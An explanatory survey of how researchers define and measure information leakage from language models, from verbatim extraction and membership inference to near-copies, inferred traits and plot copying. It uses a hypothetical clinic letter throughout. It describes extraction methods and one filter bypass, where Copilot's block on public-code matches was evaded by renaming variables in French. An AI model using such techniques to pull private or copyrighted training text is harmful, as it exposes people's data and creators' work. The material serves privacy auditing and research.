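# Defining and measuring information leakage from language models beyond verbatim copying

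## What a definition of leakage has to specify

Information leakage from a language model is what an observer learns from it about a chosen secret, beyond what the observer could have known without the model. The secret may be a text, the presence of a record in the model's training data, a fact about a person, or the answer to a dangerous question. The observer is anyone who sees the model's outputs, probabilities or internal numbers and tries to learn the secret.

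Research has concentrated on a few kinds of leakage. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) sorted 1,322 papers on AI privacy from the past decade and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or cryptographic protection for chats. Fewer than 8% dealt with leaks from the material an AI assistant works with, the inference of personal traits from innocuous text, or the gathering of scattered public facts about someone. Even for memorization, *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) found no universally accepted definition. Two auditors can therefore disagree about whether the same output leaked anything without either being mistaken.

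### How a model produces text, and where its information comes from

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and in English they average about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, so the same input can yield different outputs.

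The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it, so small differences in token probability compound. Sampling produces a full 50-token passage about 60% of the time if each token has probability 0.99, but only about 0.5% of the time if each has probability 0.9.

Training data is one of three possible sources of the information in an output. Developers train the model to predict the next token in this large body of text by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. A text in the training data is called a member, and any other text is a non-member. Memorization means that the model gives a training text a higher probability than the text's general predictability explains, and extraction means getting the model to output that text.

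Information can also come from the text a model is given when it responds. The user supplies a prompt, and the company running the service usually adds a system prompt before it. Neither changes the model's weights. Assistants with memory draw on much more. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, and notes that sensitive information can appear there.

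A definition must also separate leakage from general skill. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri et al., 2023) gives the example of training data stating that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X. A capable model may answer correctly that A studies at X, though no document says so. The correct answer alone does not show whether the model recalled it, deduced it or guessed it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) formally separates the information a model holds about a specific dataset from what it holds about the process that generates such data.

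### A letter from a clinic

Suppose a doctor at an American clinic writes: "Dear Dr Amin, I saw Helen Marsh on 4 March. She has had type 1 diabetes since she was nineteen and takes insulin four times a day." The clinic mistakenly puts the letter on a public web page, and an AI developer's crawler collects it for training. Marsh also keeps a copy among the files her own AI assistant can read.

Anyone who wants to protect this letter has to say what about it is secret. The clinic may worry about the wording, a lawyer about whether the developer used the letter at all, and Marsh about her diagnosis. A model can easily expose some of these without exposing the rest. Satvaty and colleagues imagine a training sentence that gives John Smith's phone number, and a model that later writes a story about someone who called Smith and typed that number into a phone. The story reveals the number even though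 it doesn't copy the training sentence.

"Her diagnosis" still needs narrowing, because the secret could be that Marsh has diabetes or that she has type 1 diabetes. An output that reveals only that she has some form of diabetes gives away all of the first secret but little of the second, since only about one in twenty Americans with diabetes has type 1. The American Diabetes Association's *Statistics About Diabetes* puts the figures at a little over 2 million people with type 1, out of more than 40 million with diabetes. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by defining a secret as a yes-or-no question about the text a model has been given, such as whether the user has type 1 diabetes.

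### The observer's access and prior knowledge

An observer may see only the text a model outputs, or also the probabilities behind it, or the weights themselves. More access can only help the observer, so a finding that nothing leaked applies only to observers with the stated access or less. Fairoze and colleagues fully specify their observer, who sees only sampled text, may practise beforehand on the same model with invented secrets, and must know how many digits a numeric secret has.

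A definition of leakage has to specify the reader's skill as well as its access. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it, and had them write stories. The word never appeared in any story. A reader model then saw two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular word, so guessing would be right half the time. DeepSeek V3.2 chose correctly in 78% of trials when reading its own stories, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 87% when reading the same stories. The amount of leakage therefore depends on both the text and the reader, and a test with a weak reader can miss leakage that a stronger one would detect.

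Observers also differ in what they already know. An observer's prior is the probability they give a statement before seeing the model's output, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Marsh's sister knows the diagnosis, so no output can leak it to her. A stranger who knows only that Marsh is an American adult should use the prevalence of diagnosed type 1 diabetes as their prior. *Prevalence of Diagnosed Diabetes in Adults by Diabetes Type*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports a prevalence of 0.55% in 2016 survey data, and more recent totals give about 0.6%.

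Marsh's assistant now books a hotel, asking for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how a message can reveal a condition it doesn't mention. Suppose that assistants send such a request for 60% of users with type 1 diabetes and for 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 600 have the disease, and assistants send the request for 360 of them and for 994 of the other 99,400. A hotel clerk who receives the request should therefore raise the probability that the guest has type 1 diabetes from a prior of 0.6% to a posterior of 360 out of 1,354, or about 27%. The clerk would still be wrong more often than right in concluding that the guest has the disease.

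### The baseline

Every measurement of leakage has to subtract a baseline, which is what the observer could have produced or guessed without the leak. "Without the leak" can mean several things.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) describes a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". That sentence may well be in the training data, but the name is a common placeholder, so a model that had never seen the sentence could produce it too. For the largest LLaMA and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have labelled memorized were consistent with simply being common. Similarly, a model that completes "type 1" with "diabetes" in the clinic letter reveals nothing about Helen Marsh.

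The cleanest remedy is to train a second model on the same data without the letter and compare the two. That is expensive, so auditors often run the same test on similar texts that the model cannot have seen instead. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for this comparison with a prompt that supplies a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Capable models repeat unseen text just as well as training text, so success on training text does not show extraction. For secrets in an assistant's memory, the control is easy to run. Huang and colleagues delete the sensitive entries, run the same task again, and subtract the rate at which a reader still names the condition.

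*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) examines a deeper version of this choice in the context of confidentiality in the 2020 US census. It contrasts two comparisons. A prior-to-posterior comparison measures how a data release changes an observer's beliefs. A posterior-to-posterior comparison measures how the observer's conclusions from the actual release differ from those they would have drawn if one person's record had been replaced beforehand. Kifer and colleagues prefer the second, because the first counts anything anyone learns from data as a breach, including the discovery that smoking causes cancer. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with the example of Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Research finished before he was born implies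 that his cancer risk is high, but it can't have exposed his record because it didn't include one.

The argument is persuasive for a census, where each person supplies one record, but it fits language models less well. If a letter about Marsh's brother mentions that she has type 1 diabetes, a model trained without her own letter may still output the diagnosis, and the posterior-to-posterior comparison will show no leak from her letter. That result is correct about her letter, but her diagnosis can still be exposed. To protect it, an auditor has to remove every text that reveals it.

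### How much counts as a leak

A definition of leakage has to set separate thresholds for how sure the auditor must be that anything leaked and how much the observer must gain before it matters.

An auditor's certainty depends on the test's false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members it wrongly flags. If an auditor runs a membership test on 1,000 letters written after the model's training ended, and the test flags 50, the rate is 5%. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 letters containing ten members would produce about 50 false flags and at most ten true ones. Short texts are especially prone to false positives. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, reproduced the next ten tokens of unseen Wikipedia passages about 24% as often as it did for passages from its training data. Roughly a quarter of its apparent ten-token extractions were therefore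 false positives.

The size of the gain depends on how many guesses or samples the observer gets. Huang and colleagues tested messages from GPT-6.1-Sol, which was instructed to protect privacy. A reader of the messages named the user's condition on its first guess in 21.0% of cases and within three guesses in 25.2%, after subtraction of the control rate. Cooper and colleagues found that a book passage with a generation probability as low as one in 10<sup>27</sup> can be good evidence of memorization if comparable unseen text is even less probable. No one sampling outputs would ever see that passage, so someone worried about users of a chatbot can ignore it, but someone auditing what the weights contain should count it.

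### Five outcomes for one letter

Suppose a stranger types "Dear Dr Amin, I saw Helen Marsh" and the model supplies the rest of the letter word for word. Both the wording and the diagnosis it contains have leaked, and the match is strong evidence that the letter was in the training data. If the stranger had pasted in the whole letter and asked for a copy, nothing would have leaked, because the stranger already had the text.

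In this case, the model **paraphrases** the letter, saying that Helen Marsh has injected insulin since her teens because of an autoimmune form of diabetes. An auditor who searches for the letter's text finds no match, but Marsh has lost as much privacy as in the first case.

**A sign of membership.** The model gives the letter far higher probability than it gives comparable letters it has never seen. An observer who already has the letter learns only that the developer trained on it, which may be all that a lawyer wants to know. An observer who is unsure of the diagnosis could learn more by writing one version of the letter with diabetes and another with asthma, then checking which one the model gives higher probability. Hartmann and colleagues note that a perfect membership test would allow this kind of inference, though practical tests are far from perfect.

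**A correct guess from clues.** The hotel clerk reads the request for a refrigerator and suspects diabetes. If the assistant based the request on the letter in Marsh's files, the diagnosis leaked, because the clerk would not have had that clue without the letter. Suppose instead that a stranger gives Marsh's public photographs to a chatbot, which notices a glucose monitor on her arm. The resulting guess is as correct and unwelcome as the clerk's. The chatbot helped the stranger guess better than they would have alone, but the letter played no part in the guess.

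**A general medical fact.** The model has learned from many thousands of letters that people with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin. A colleague who has seen Marsh inject herself asks the model what that might mean, and after reading the answer thinks diabetes more likely. The colleague now knows more about Marsh than before, but no more than a model trained without her letter would have revealed. Most privacy researchers would use that second baseline and say that the leakage is zero. The same baseline doesn't work when the secret is itself general knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. Removing one document would again change almost nothing, yet the auditor wants to stop the model from revealing the answer, so the baseline has to be what the observer could do without the model.

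| Outcome | Secret: the wording | Secret: presence in training data | Secret: Marsh's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter repeated exactly | Leak | Leak | Leak |
| Letter paraphrased | Only if the definition covers rewording | Weak evidence, since another text could be the source | Leak |
| Sign of membership | No leak | Leak | Only if the observer can test rival versions, or membership itself implies the disease |
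| Correct guess from clues | No leak | No leak | Leak from the letter only if the clues depend on it |
| General medical fact | No leak | No leak | Leak against the observer's prior; none against a model trained without the letter |

### The families of definitions

Under definitions of exact reproduction, a model leaks when it outputs a memorized training text word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists variants that differ mainly in what the prompt may contain. Near-copy measures include copies with up to a stated amount of editing, and measures of non-literal copying cover a source's events, characters or argument restated in different words. Counterfactual memorization is the difference in a model's performance on a text between training with it and training without it. Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a model's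 behaviour whether a given text was in the training data. Differential privacy guarantees, through the training process, that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome only slightly. Measures of inferential leakage score how well an observer can infer a sensitive fact that the output does not state. Quantitative information flow measures how much an observer's guess improves, often in bits. Near access-freeness, designed for copyright, requires a model's outputs to be almost as likely under a model trained without the protected work. For hazardous knowledge, impermissible information leakage measures how far a model's answers raise an observer's belief in a dangerous correct answer, and uplift measures how much better a person or system performs a dangerous task because of the model.

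## Measuring exact reproduction of training text

The most direct test for leakage checks whether a model will output a training text word for word. An auditor chooses a passage from the training data, splits it into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix, and scores how readily the model produces the suffix. Researchers usually make each part 50 tokens long. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that 50 tokens averaged about 25 words in the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open models.

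For the clinic letter, the prefix could be "Dear Dr Amin, I saw Helen Marsh on 4 March. She has had", and the suffix would then be "type 1 diabetes since she was nineteen and takes insulin four times a day". The result depends on whether the auditor scores a single output or the probability of the suffix.

### Scoring a single output

Discoverable extraction uses a single output from greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly. Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, so the result is either yes or no.

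This definition grew out of a looser one. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues called a string extractable if any prompt made it the model's most likely continuation. They used the term *k*-eidetic memorization for an extractable string that appears in at most *k* training documents, because leaking a phone number from a single web page is more worrying than leaking a phrase found on thousands. They sampled text from OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected 1,800 samples, mostly by looking for text to which GPT-2 assigned an unusually high probability compared with a reference such as another model. More than 600 of the samples were exact training text.

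Those 600 strings made up at least 0.00000015% of GPT-2's training data. Two years later, Carlini, Lee and colleagues prompted GPT-J with prefixes from its own training data and found that it had memorized at least 1% of that data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) offers two possible explanations for such gaps. Prompting with training prefixes may extract far more text than an outsider's prompts can, or outsiders may already have been extracting a great deal of training text without being able to confirm it. Either way, an auditor who has the training data should use it, because the amount of text an outsider can confirm is a poor measure of how much the model has memorized.

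Greedy decoding can also miss text that users would see. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, another open model. Given the first 50 tokens of a training passage, the model ranked the correct token first at each of the next 36 steps. At the 37th step it ranked the correct token second, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the rest of the output diverged from the source. Sampling would have produced the full 50-token suffix 16.2% of the time.

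### Scoring the probability of the suffix

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no answer with the probability *p* that one sampled output reproduces the whole suffix. For a suffix of *k* tokens, *p* is the product of the token probabilities:

*p* = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(token *k* | prefix, tokens 1 to *k* − 1)

The auditor can calculate *p* without generating text by running the model once over the whole passage, which gives the probability of each token given the tokens before it. An auditor who can see only the model's text output has to estimate *p* by sampling many outputs and counting the matches. The decoding settings also affect *p*. Hayes and colleagues sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which gives a suffix zero probability if any of its tokens falls outside the top 40.

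From *p*, the auditor can work out how many attempts an observer would need. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of seeing the text at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 0.001 for the suffix of the clinic letter, a stranger who tries once has a 0.1% chance of reading Marsh's diagnosis in the doctor's own words. After 1,000 attempts the chance is 63%, and after about 3,000 it is 95%. When *p* is small, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* attempts. For the Pythia passage, where *p* is 16.2%, it takes only 17.

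Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the predicted ones. Papers and audit tools such as *PrivacyGuard* (2025) call this test (*n*, *p*)-discoverable extraction. Here *p* is the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts, not in a single attempt.

The formula does not specify how many attempts to allow, and the right number depends on the secret. Someone looking for a credit card number can check each candidate elsewhere, so one correct candidate among thousands may be enough.

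Measured extraction rates depend heavily on whether the test uses greedy decoding or repeated sampling. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in its training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them, while the rate with unlimited sampling reached 9.04%. But the greedy rate overstated the risk from a user with few attempts. The share of emails with at least an even chance of appearing came close to 1.3% only after about 17 attempts per email. The scoring method also changed which of two models appeared to leak more. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher probabilistic rate at every number of attempts.

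### Why a match does not prove memorization

A model can output a training text that it never memorized, most obviously when a user supplies the text and asks for it to be repeated. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used only short prompts because such requests would make every string extractable under their definition. When Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat supplied passages, it repeated 70.1% of 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 later ones.

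Prompts can also give away the answer in less obvious ways. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a text counts as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model output it. Cooper and colleagues adapted this method for Llama 2 13B. The search found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. That prompt contained several of the remark's words, including "worst" and "scenario".

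A similar dispute surrounds *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study that fine-tuned commercial models on novels and then prompted them with plot summaries of other books. Its main measure counts every matching run of five or more words. Cooper and colleagues object that a model could assemble such short runs from words in the summary, and that the study did not try the same procedure on unseen books. These objections give good reason to doubt the totals, but much less reason to doubt the longest matches, which exceeded 460 words according to a passage quoted in Authors Alliance's *On Memorization*.

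Some text is easy to predict even when the prompt does not contain the answer, so a model can complete it without having memorized it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-Neo on passages from its training data, in a sample weighted towards text that occurs many times. A version with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages. GPT-2, a model of similar size trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Most of GPT-Neo's matches were therefore due to memorization, a conclusion that requires the comparison with GPT-2.

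### Setting a threshold with matched controls

Cooper and colleagues turned this kind of check into a test with a stated error rate. Their matched comparison has five steps:

1. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding method and the score before looking at any results.
2. Collect controls, which are non-members chosen in the same way as the passages under test and similar in source, format and length. For OLMo 2 32B, whose training data ends in December 2023, the team tested 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated 2021 to 2023. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024.
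3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.
4. Score the controls and rank them. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, the fifth-highest control score becomes the threshold.
5. Score each passage under test, and claim memorization only if its score is above the threshold.

If a new passage is a non-member of the same kind as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. It beats the fifth-highest control only if it ranks in the top five, which happens with probability 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues call this the certified false-positive rate.

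With 5,000 controls, an auditor cannot certify any rate below 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. The 0.1% rate is an average over all the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn, and for 95% of those sets the true rate lies between about 0.03% and 0.2%. The rate applies to each passage separately, so an auditor who tests 5,000 non-members should expect about five false claims.

The results for OLMo 2 32B depend heavily on the length of the suffix. Greedy decoding gives only a match or a mismatch, so there is no threshold to adjust. Instead, the controls provide a baseline false-positive rate.

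| OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Training suffixes reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability a suffix must exceed at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training suffixes above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The model often guesses short suffixes correctly, so the tenfold difference in the top row does not mean that short suffixes reveal ten times as much memorization. When the suffix was a single token, greedy decoding matched 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls. A 10-token suffix needs a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because some unseen Wikipedia text scores almost as high. The model almost never produces 50 tokens of unseen text exactly, so even a probability of one in 100,000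 is strong evidence of memorization at that length. With that lower threshold, the probabilistic test found more than three times as many memorized 50-token suffixes as greedy decoding.

The suffix of the clinic letter has only about 15 tokens, and doctors write many sentences like it. A match would be weak evidence unless the auditor had also tested recent letters of the same length and style, preferably from the same clinic.

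Choosing controls is hard because new pages quote old ones. The 0.04% floor for 50-token suffixes comes from a single control that the model reproduced, and that control contained text from before the training cutoff, so the true floor is lower. The team found 12 such contaminated controls among the 5,000. These tend to score high and raise the threshold, which hides memorization. At the strictest rate that 5,000 controls allow, removing the 12 raised the measured share of memorized suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06%.

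Poorly matched controls can also cause the opposite error. If they are harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold will be too low and the auditor will claim too much. Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails with unseen emails from a collection made for spam research. With 500,000 attempts, 4.4% of the Enron suffixes had at least a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. The gap is too wide to be a coincidence, but the two collections differ in style as well as in whether the model was trained on them, so 0.3% is not a reliable error rate for business email.

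### Memorized text that nobody could extract

An auditor may want to know how much of one book a model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues examined Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1, and used Brown's *The Secret of Secrets*, published in 2025, as a control. They moved through each book in small steps, at each step scoring a 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it. To set a threshold, they removed control passages that quoted earlier sources and rounded the highest remaining score up to the next power of ten, which was 10<sup>−21</sup> for Llama 3.1 70B.

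Passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. The same method, with a separate control book and threshold for each book, gave 53.3% for Suzanne Collins's *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

These figures have no certified false-positive rate. Each threshold depends on a single control book, whose overlapping passages are not independent, and a different control could have given a different threshold. But the main finding doesn't depend on the exact threshold. Raising the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* by a factor of 100,000 still leaves 55.6% of the book above it.

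Most of this text would never appear in an output. A passage with a probability of 10<sup>−21</sup> needs about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if its score is above the threshold from the matched comparison and a fixed procedure is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

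They used 100,000 attempts as an example of a realistic limit. At that limit, a passage needs a probability of at least 0.00003 to have a 95% chance of appearing, according to the query formula. Passages that met this threshold covered 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The figure rose to 18.7% when the team also accepted copies with up to five token edits. The model had memorized more than two-thirds of the book, but a user could extract only about an eighth of it exactly within 100,000 attempts.

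Even that smaller share depends on the extraction method. Beam search, which keeps many partial continuations at once and extends the most probable ones, recovered exact text covering 1.8% of the book that random sampling would not have reached in 100,000 attempts. It used about as much computation as drawing 20 samples per passage.

All of these figures apply to a user who already has 50 tokens of the book and is trying to get the next 50. They do not measure how often the text would appear by accident. An essay by Cooper and Grimmelmann, which Authors Alliance quotes, reserves "extraction" for deliberate attempts and uses "regurgitation" for copies that a model produces regardless of the user's intent.

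### Completing text that was not in the training data

Some researchers doubt that extraction is reliable evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues name two papers from 2025 that take this view: *Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on*, by Liu and colleagues, and the paper by Morris and colleagues on how much language models memorize. Both argue that models can exactly complete passages that were not in their training data. If so, a lawyer who gets a model to complete the clinic letter has not shown that the developer trained the model on it.

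Cooper and colleagues reply that neither paper removed near-duplicates of training text from the passages it treated as unseen. The training data may lack one exact version of a line from the US Constitution but contain others with different punctuation or a changed word. A model that completes the missing version has probably memorized the others. Their definition therefore counts a passage as a non-member only if the training data contains nothing sufficiently close to it. They add that if one extraction procedure fails, that does not discredit a different procedure with properly matched controls.

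The reply is a convincing defence of extraction as evidence that a model has memorized some wording. It is less useful for finding out where the wording came from. If another website had copied the clinic letter and changed the date, a successful extraction would show that the model had memorized the doctor's sentences, but not that the developer had collected them from the clinic's page. Membership tests have the same problem.

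### When extraction fails

A failed extraction shows only that one procedure did not produce the text, which may still have been in the training data. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on Joseph Finder's novel *Killer Instinct*, but only one passage from the book scored above the threshold set using a later Finder novel.

A different prompt can also extract a passage that an earlier prompt did not. Carlini, Lee and colleagues extracted 33% of their test passages from a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters when they supplied 50 tokens of context, and 65% when they supplied 450. An outsider is unlikely to have that much of the text already, but an auditor with the training data does, and should try long prefixes as well as short ones.

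Text placed before the prefix can also change whether a suffix is extractable. This matters because many products insert retrieved documents into the prompt. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, using 50,000 web passages and three open models. They scored each suffix with its prefix alone, with a related document before the prefix, and with an unrelated document before the prefix. Adding a document usually reduced the number of extractable suffixes, but some suffixes became extractable only when a document was present. Nearly all the changes involved borderline cases, and the most probable suffixes remained extractable in all three conditions.

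The study used a fixed probability cutoff of about one in nine million instead of matched controls, so some of its borderline suffixes may have been predictable rather than memorized. When a related document came before the prefix, it could also have supplied some of the missing words. This is much less plausible for the suffixes that became extractable after an unrelated document, so an auditor who tests only prefixes with nothing before them can miss text that a product would reveal.

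Safeguards can keep memorized text out of a product's ordinary answers without removing it from the model, so the product's outputs do not show what the model has memorized.

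## Measuring near-copies, paraphrases and learned facts

An exact-match test misses a copy that differs from its source by one comma. To catch such copies, an auditor has to decide how much difference to allow. This decision is harder when comparing meaning than when comparing wording.

### Counting edits

The usual measure for near-verbatim copies is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The auditor sets a tolerance, ε, and counts an output as a copy if its distance from the source is at most ε. A tolerance of zero means exact matching. Software usually counts characters or tokens, but words are easier to follow. Here are three possible outputs compared with a sentence adapted from the clinic letter, "She has had type 1 diabetes since she was nineteen":

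| Output | Word edits | Correct diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| She has had type 2 diabetes since she was nineteen | 1 | No |
| She has had type 1 diabetes since the age of nineteen | 3 | Yes |
| Her type 1 diabetes began at nineteen | 6 | Yes |

With a tolerance of two edits, only the output with the wrong diagnosis counts as a copy. That result works for someone protecting the doctor's wording, but not for Marsh. The tolerance must also suit the length of the text. Five edits change at most a tenth of a 50-token suffix, but they could change a third of the clinic letter's 15-token suffix, including the name of the disease.

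### The probability of a near copy

For exact copies, the auditor calculates the probability of one particular suffix. For near copies, the auditor needs the total probability of every suffix within the tolerance:

*p*<sub>ε</sub> = sum of P(*v* | prefix) over all continuations *v* within ε edits of the true suffix

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Given the first 50 tokens, Llama 1 13B produces the exact suffix with probability 14.3%. Greedy decoding gives a slightly different continuation, which has probability 14.8%, and a third variant has probability 6.7%. The probability of a near copy is at least the sum of these three, 35.8%.

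Nobody can add up all the variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion 50-token strings lie within two substitutions of any given suffix. The auditor could instead sample outputs and count the near copies, but a reliable estimate of a probability around 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage. Decoding-constrained beam search costs only about as much as drawing 20 samples:

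1. Start from the prefix and extend it with each of the 40 most probable next tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable partial continuations, extend each with its own 40 most probable tokens, and again keep the best 20.
3. Repeat until the last token, then keep all of the final candidates, up to 800, with their exact probabilities.
4. Add up the probabilities of the candidates within the tolerance.

The total is a lower bound because the search may have discarded some near copies. For the *Gatsby* passage, allowing up to five token edits gave a total of 71.6%, five times the probability of the exact suffix.

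The search works because memorized text mostly follows the model's most likely tokens. If a 50-token continuation has a probability of at least 0.1%, at most nine of its tokens can differ from the model's most likely token at that step, so it stays among the highest-ranked options, which the search covers. In a check on one passage, the bound was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples.

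The team then tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data. The second row counts passages with a probability of at least 0.1%.

| Share of passages extracted | Exact copies only | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic extraction | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Rates for 5,000 passages written after the training cutoff stayed near zero, so coincidence explains little of the increase. Many of the differences are trivial. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *Gatsby* were extractable only when near copies counted, and for 1,289 of them the exact suffix had zero probability under the sampling settings. In one such case, the model had a 77.7% chance of producing a version that differed by as little as a space after a dash.

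Cooper and colleagues, who use a matched comparison to set the threshold for claiming memorization, point out that a successful near-verbatim test supports a claim that the model memorized some version within ε edits of the tested text, not necessarily the tested text itself. The auditor must apply the same tolerance when checking that the controls are non-members.

### Why blocking exact matches fails

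Developers can stop a model from outputting exact copies by checking its output against the training data. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed that this gives little protection. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. With that option on, Copilot did not complete a famous function from the video game *Quake* when the researchers typed the start of it. When they changed the variable names to French, it wrote out the function with the French names.

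The team also built a stricter filter, MemFree, which checks each token before the model outputs it. If the token would complete a sequence of a set length found in the training data, MemFree makes the model choose a different one. With this filter in place, the models produced near copies with misspellings, altered punctuation or "&" instead of "and".

To estimate how much exact matching misses, the researchers counted an unfiltered output as a copy if its BLEU score, which measures overlap in short word sequences, exceeded 0.75. They found up to twice as many memorized passages as with exact matching, but warned that human readers might not recognize all of them as copies. The later work on beam search largely removes that doubt for small edits, because it found almost no near copies of text outside the training data.

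Suppressing exact copies can increase the number of close ones. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) tested a method that steers Pythia 2.8B away from memorized text. At a weak setting, exact reproduction fell, but the share of outputs that were close to the source in meaning without being exact copies rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of that rise may come from outputs that would have been exact copies, since changing one word is enough to turn an exact copy into a close one. Either way, a developer who tracked only exact matches would have overestimated the improvement.

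### Shared events and characters

A model can retell a novel's plot without writing a sentence that is within five edits of any sentence in the novel. The benchmark *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measures such retelling as well as literal copying.

For **literal copying**, the model receives 200 words from one of 16 novels and continues the text. The output counts as a copy if its ROUGE-L score against the novel's next 50 words exceeds 0.8. ROUGE-L measures how many words the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

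To measure **non-literal copying**, the benchmark gives the model the opening of a story, based on an event in one of 118 novels, and instructs it to write an original story. Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model, then checks the new story for about twenty key events that GPT-4 extracted beforehand from a study guide to the novel. A text search looks for the characters' names, ignoring any in the prompt. The benchmark reports the share of stories that pass a threshold of five events and the share that pass a threshold of three characters.

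| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

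The columns are not comparable because they come from different prompts, books and thresholds. Comparisons within a column are safer. GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events, so a test of literal copying alone would have ranked the two models incorrectly for plot copying.

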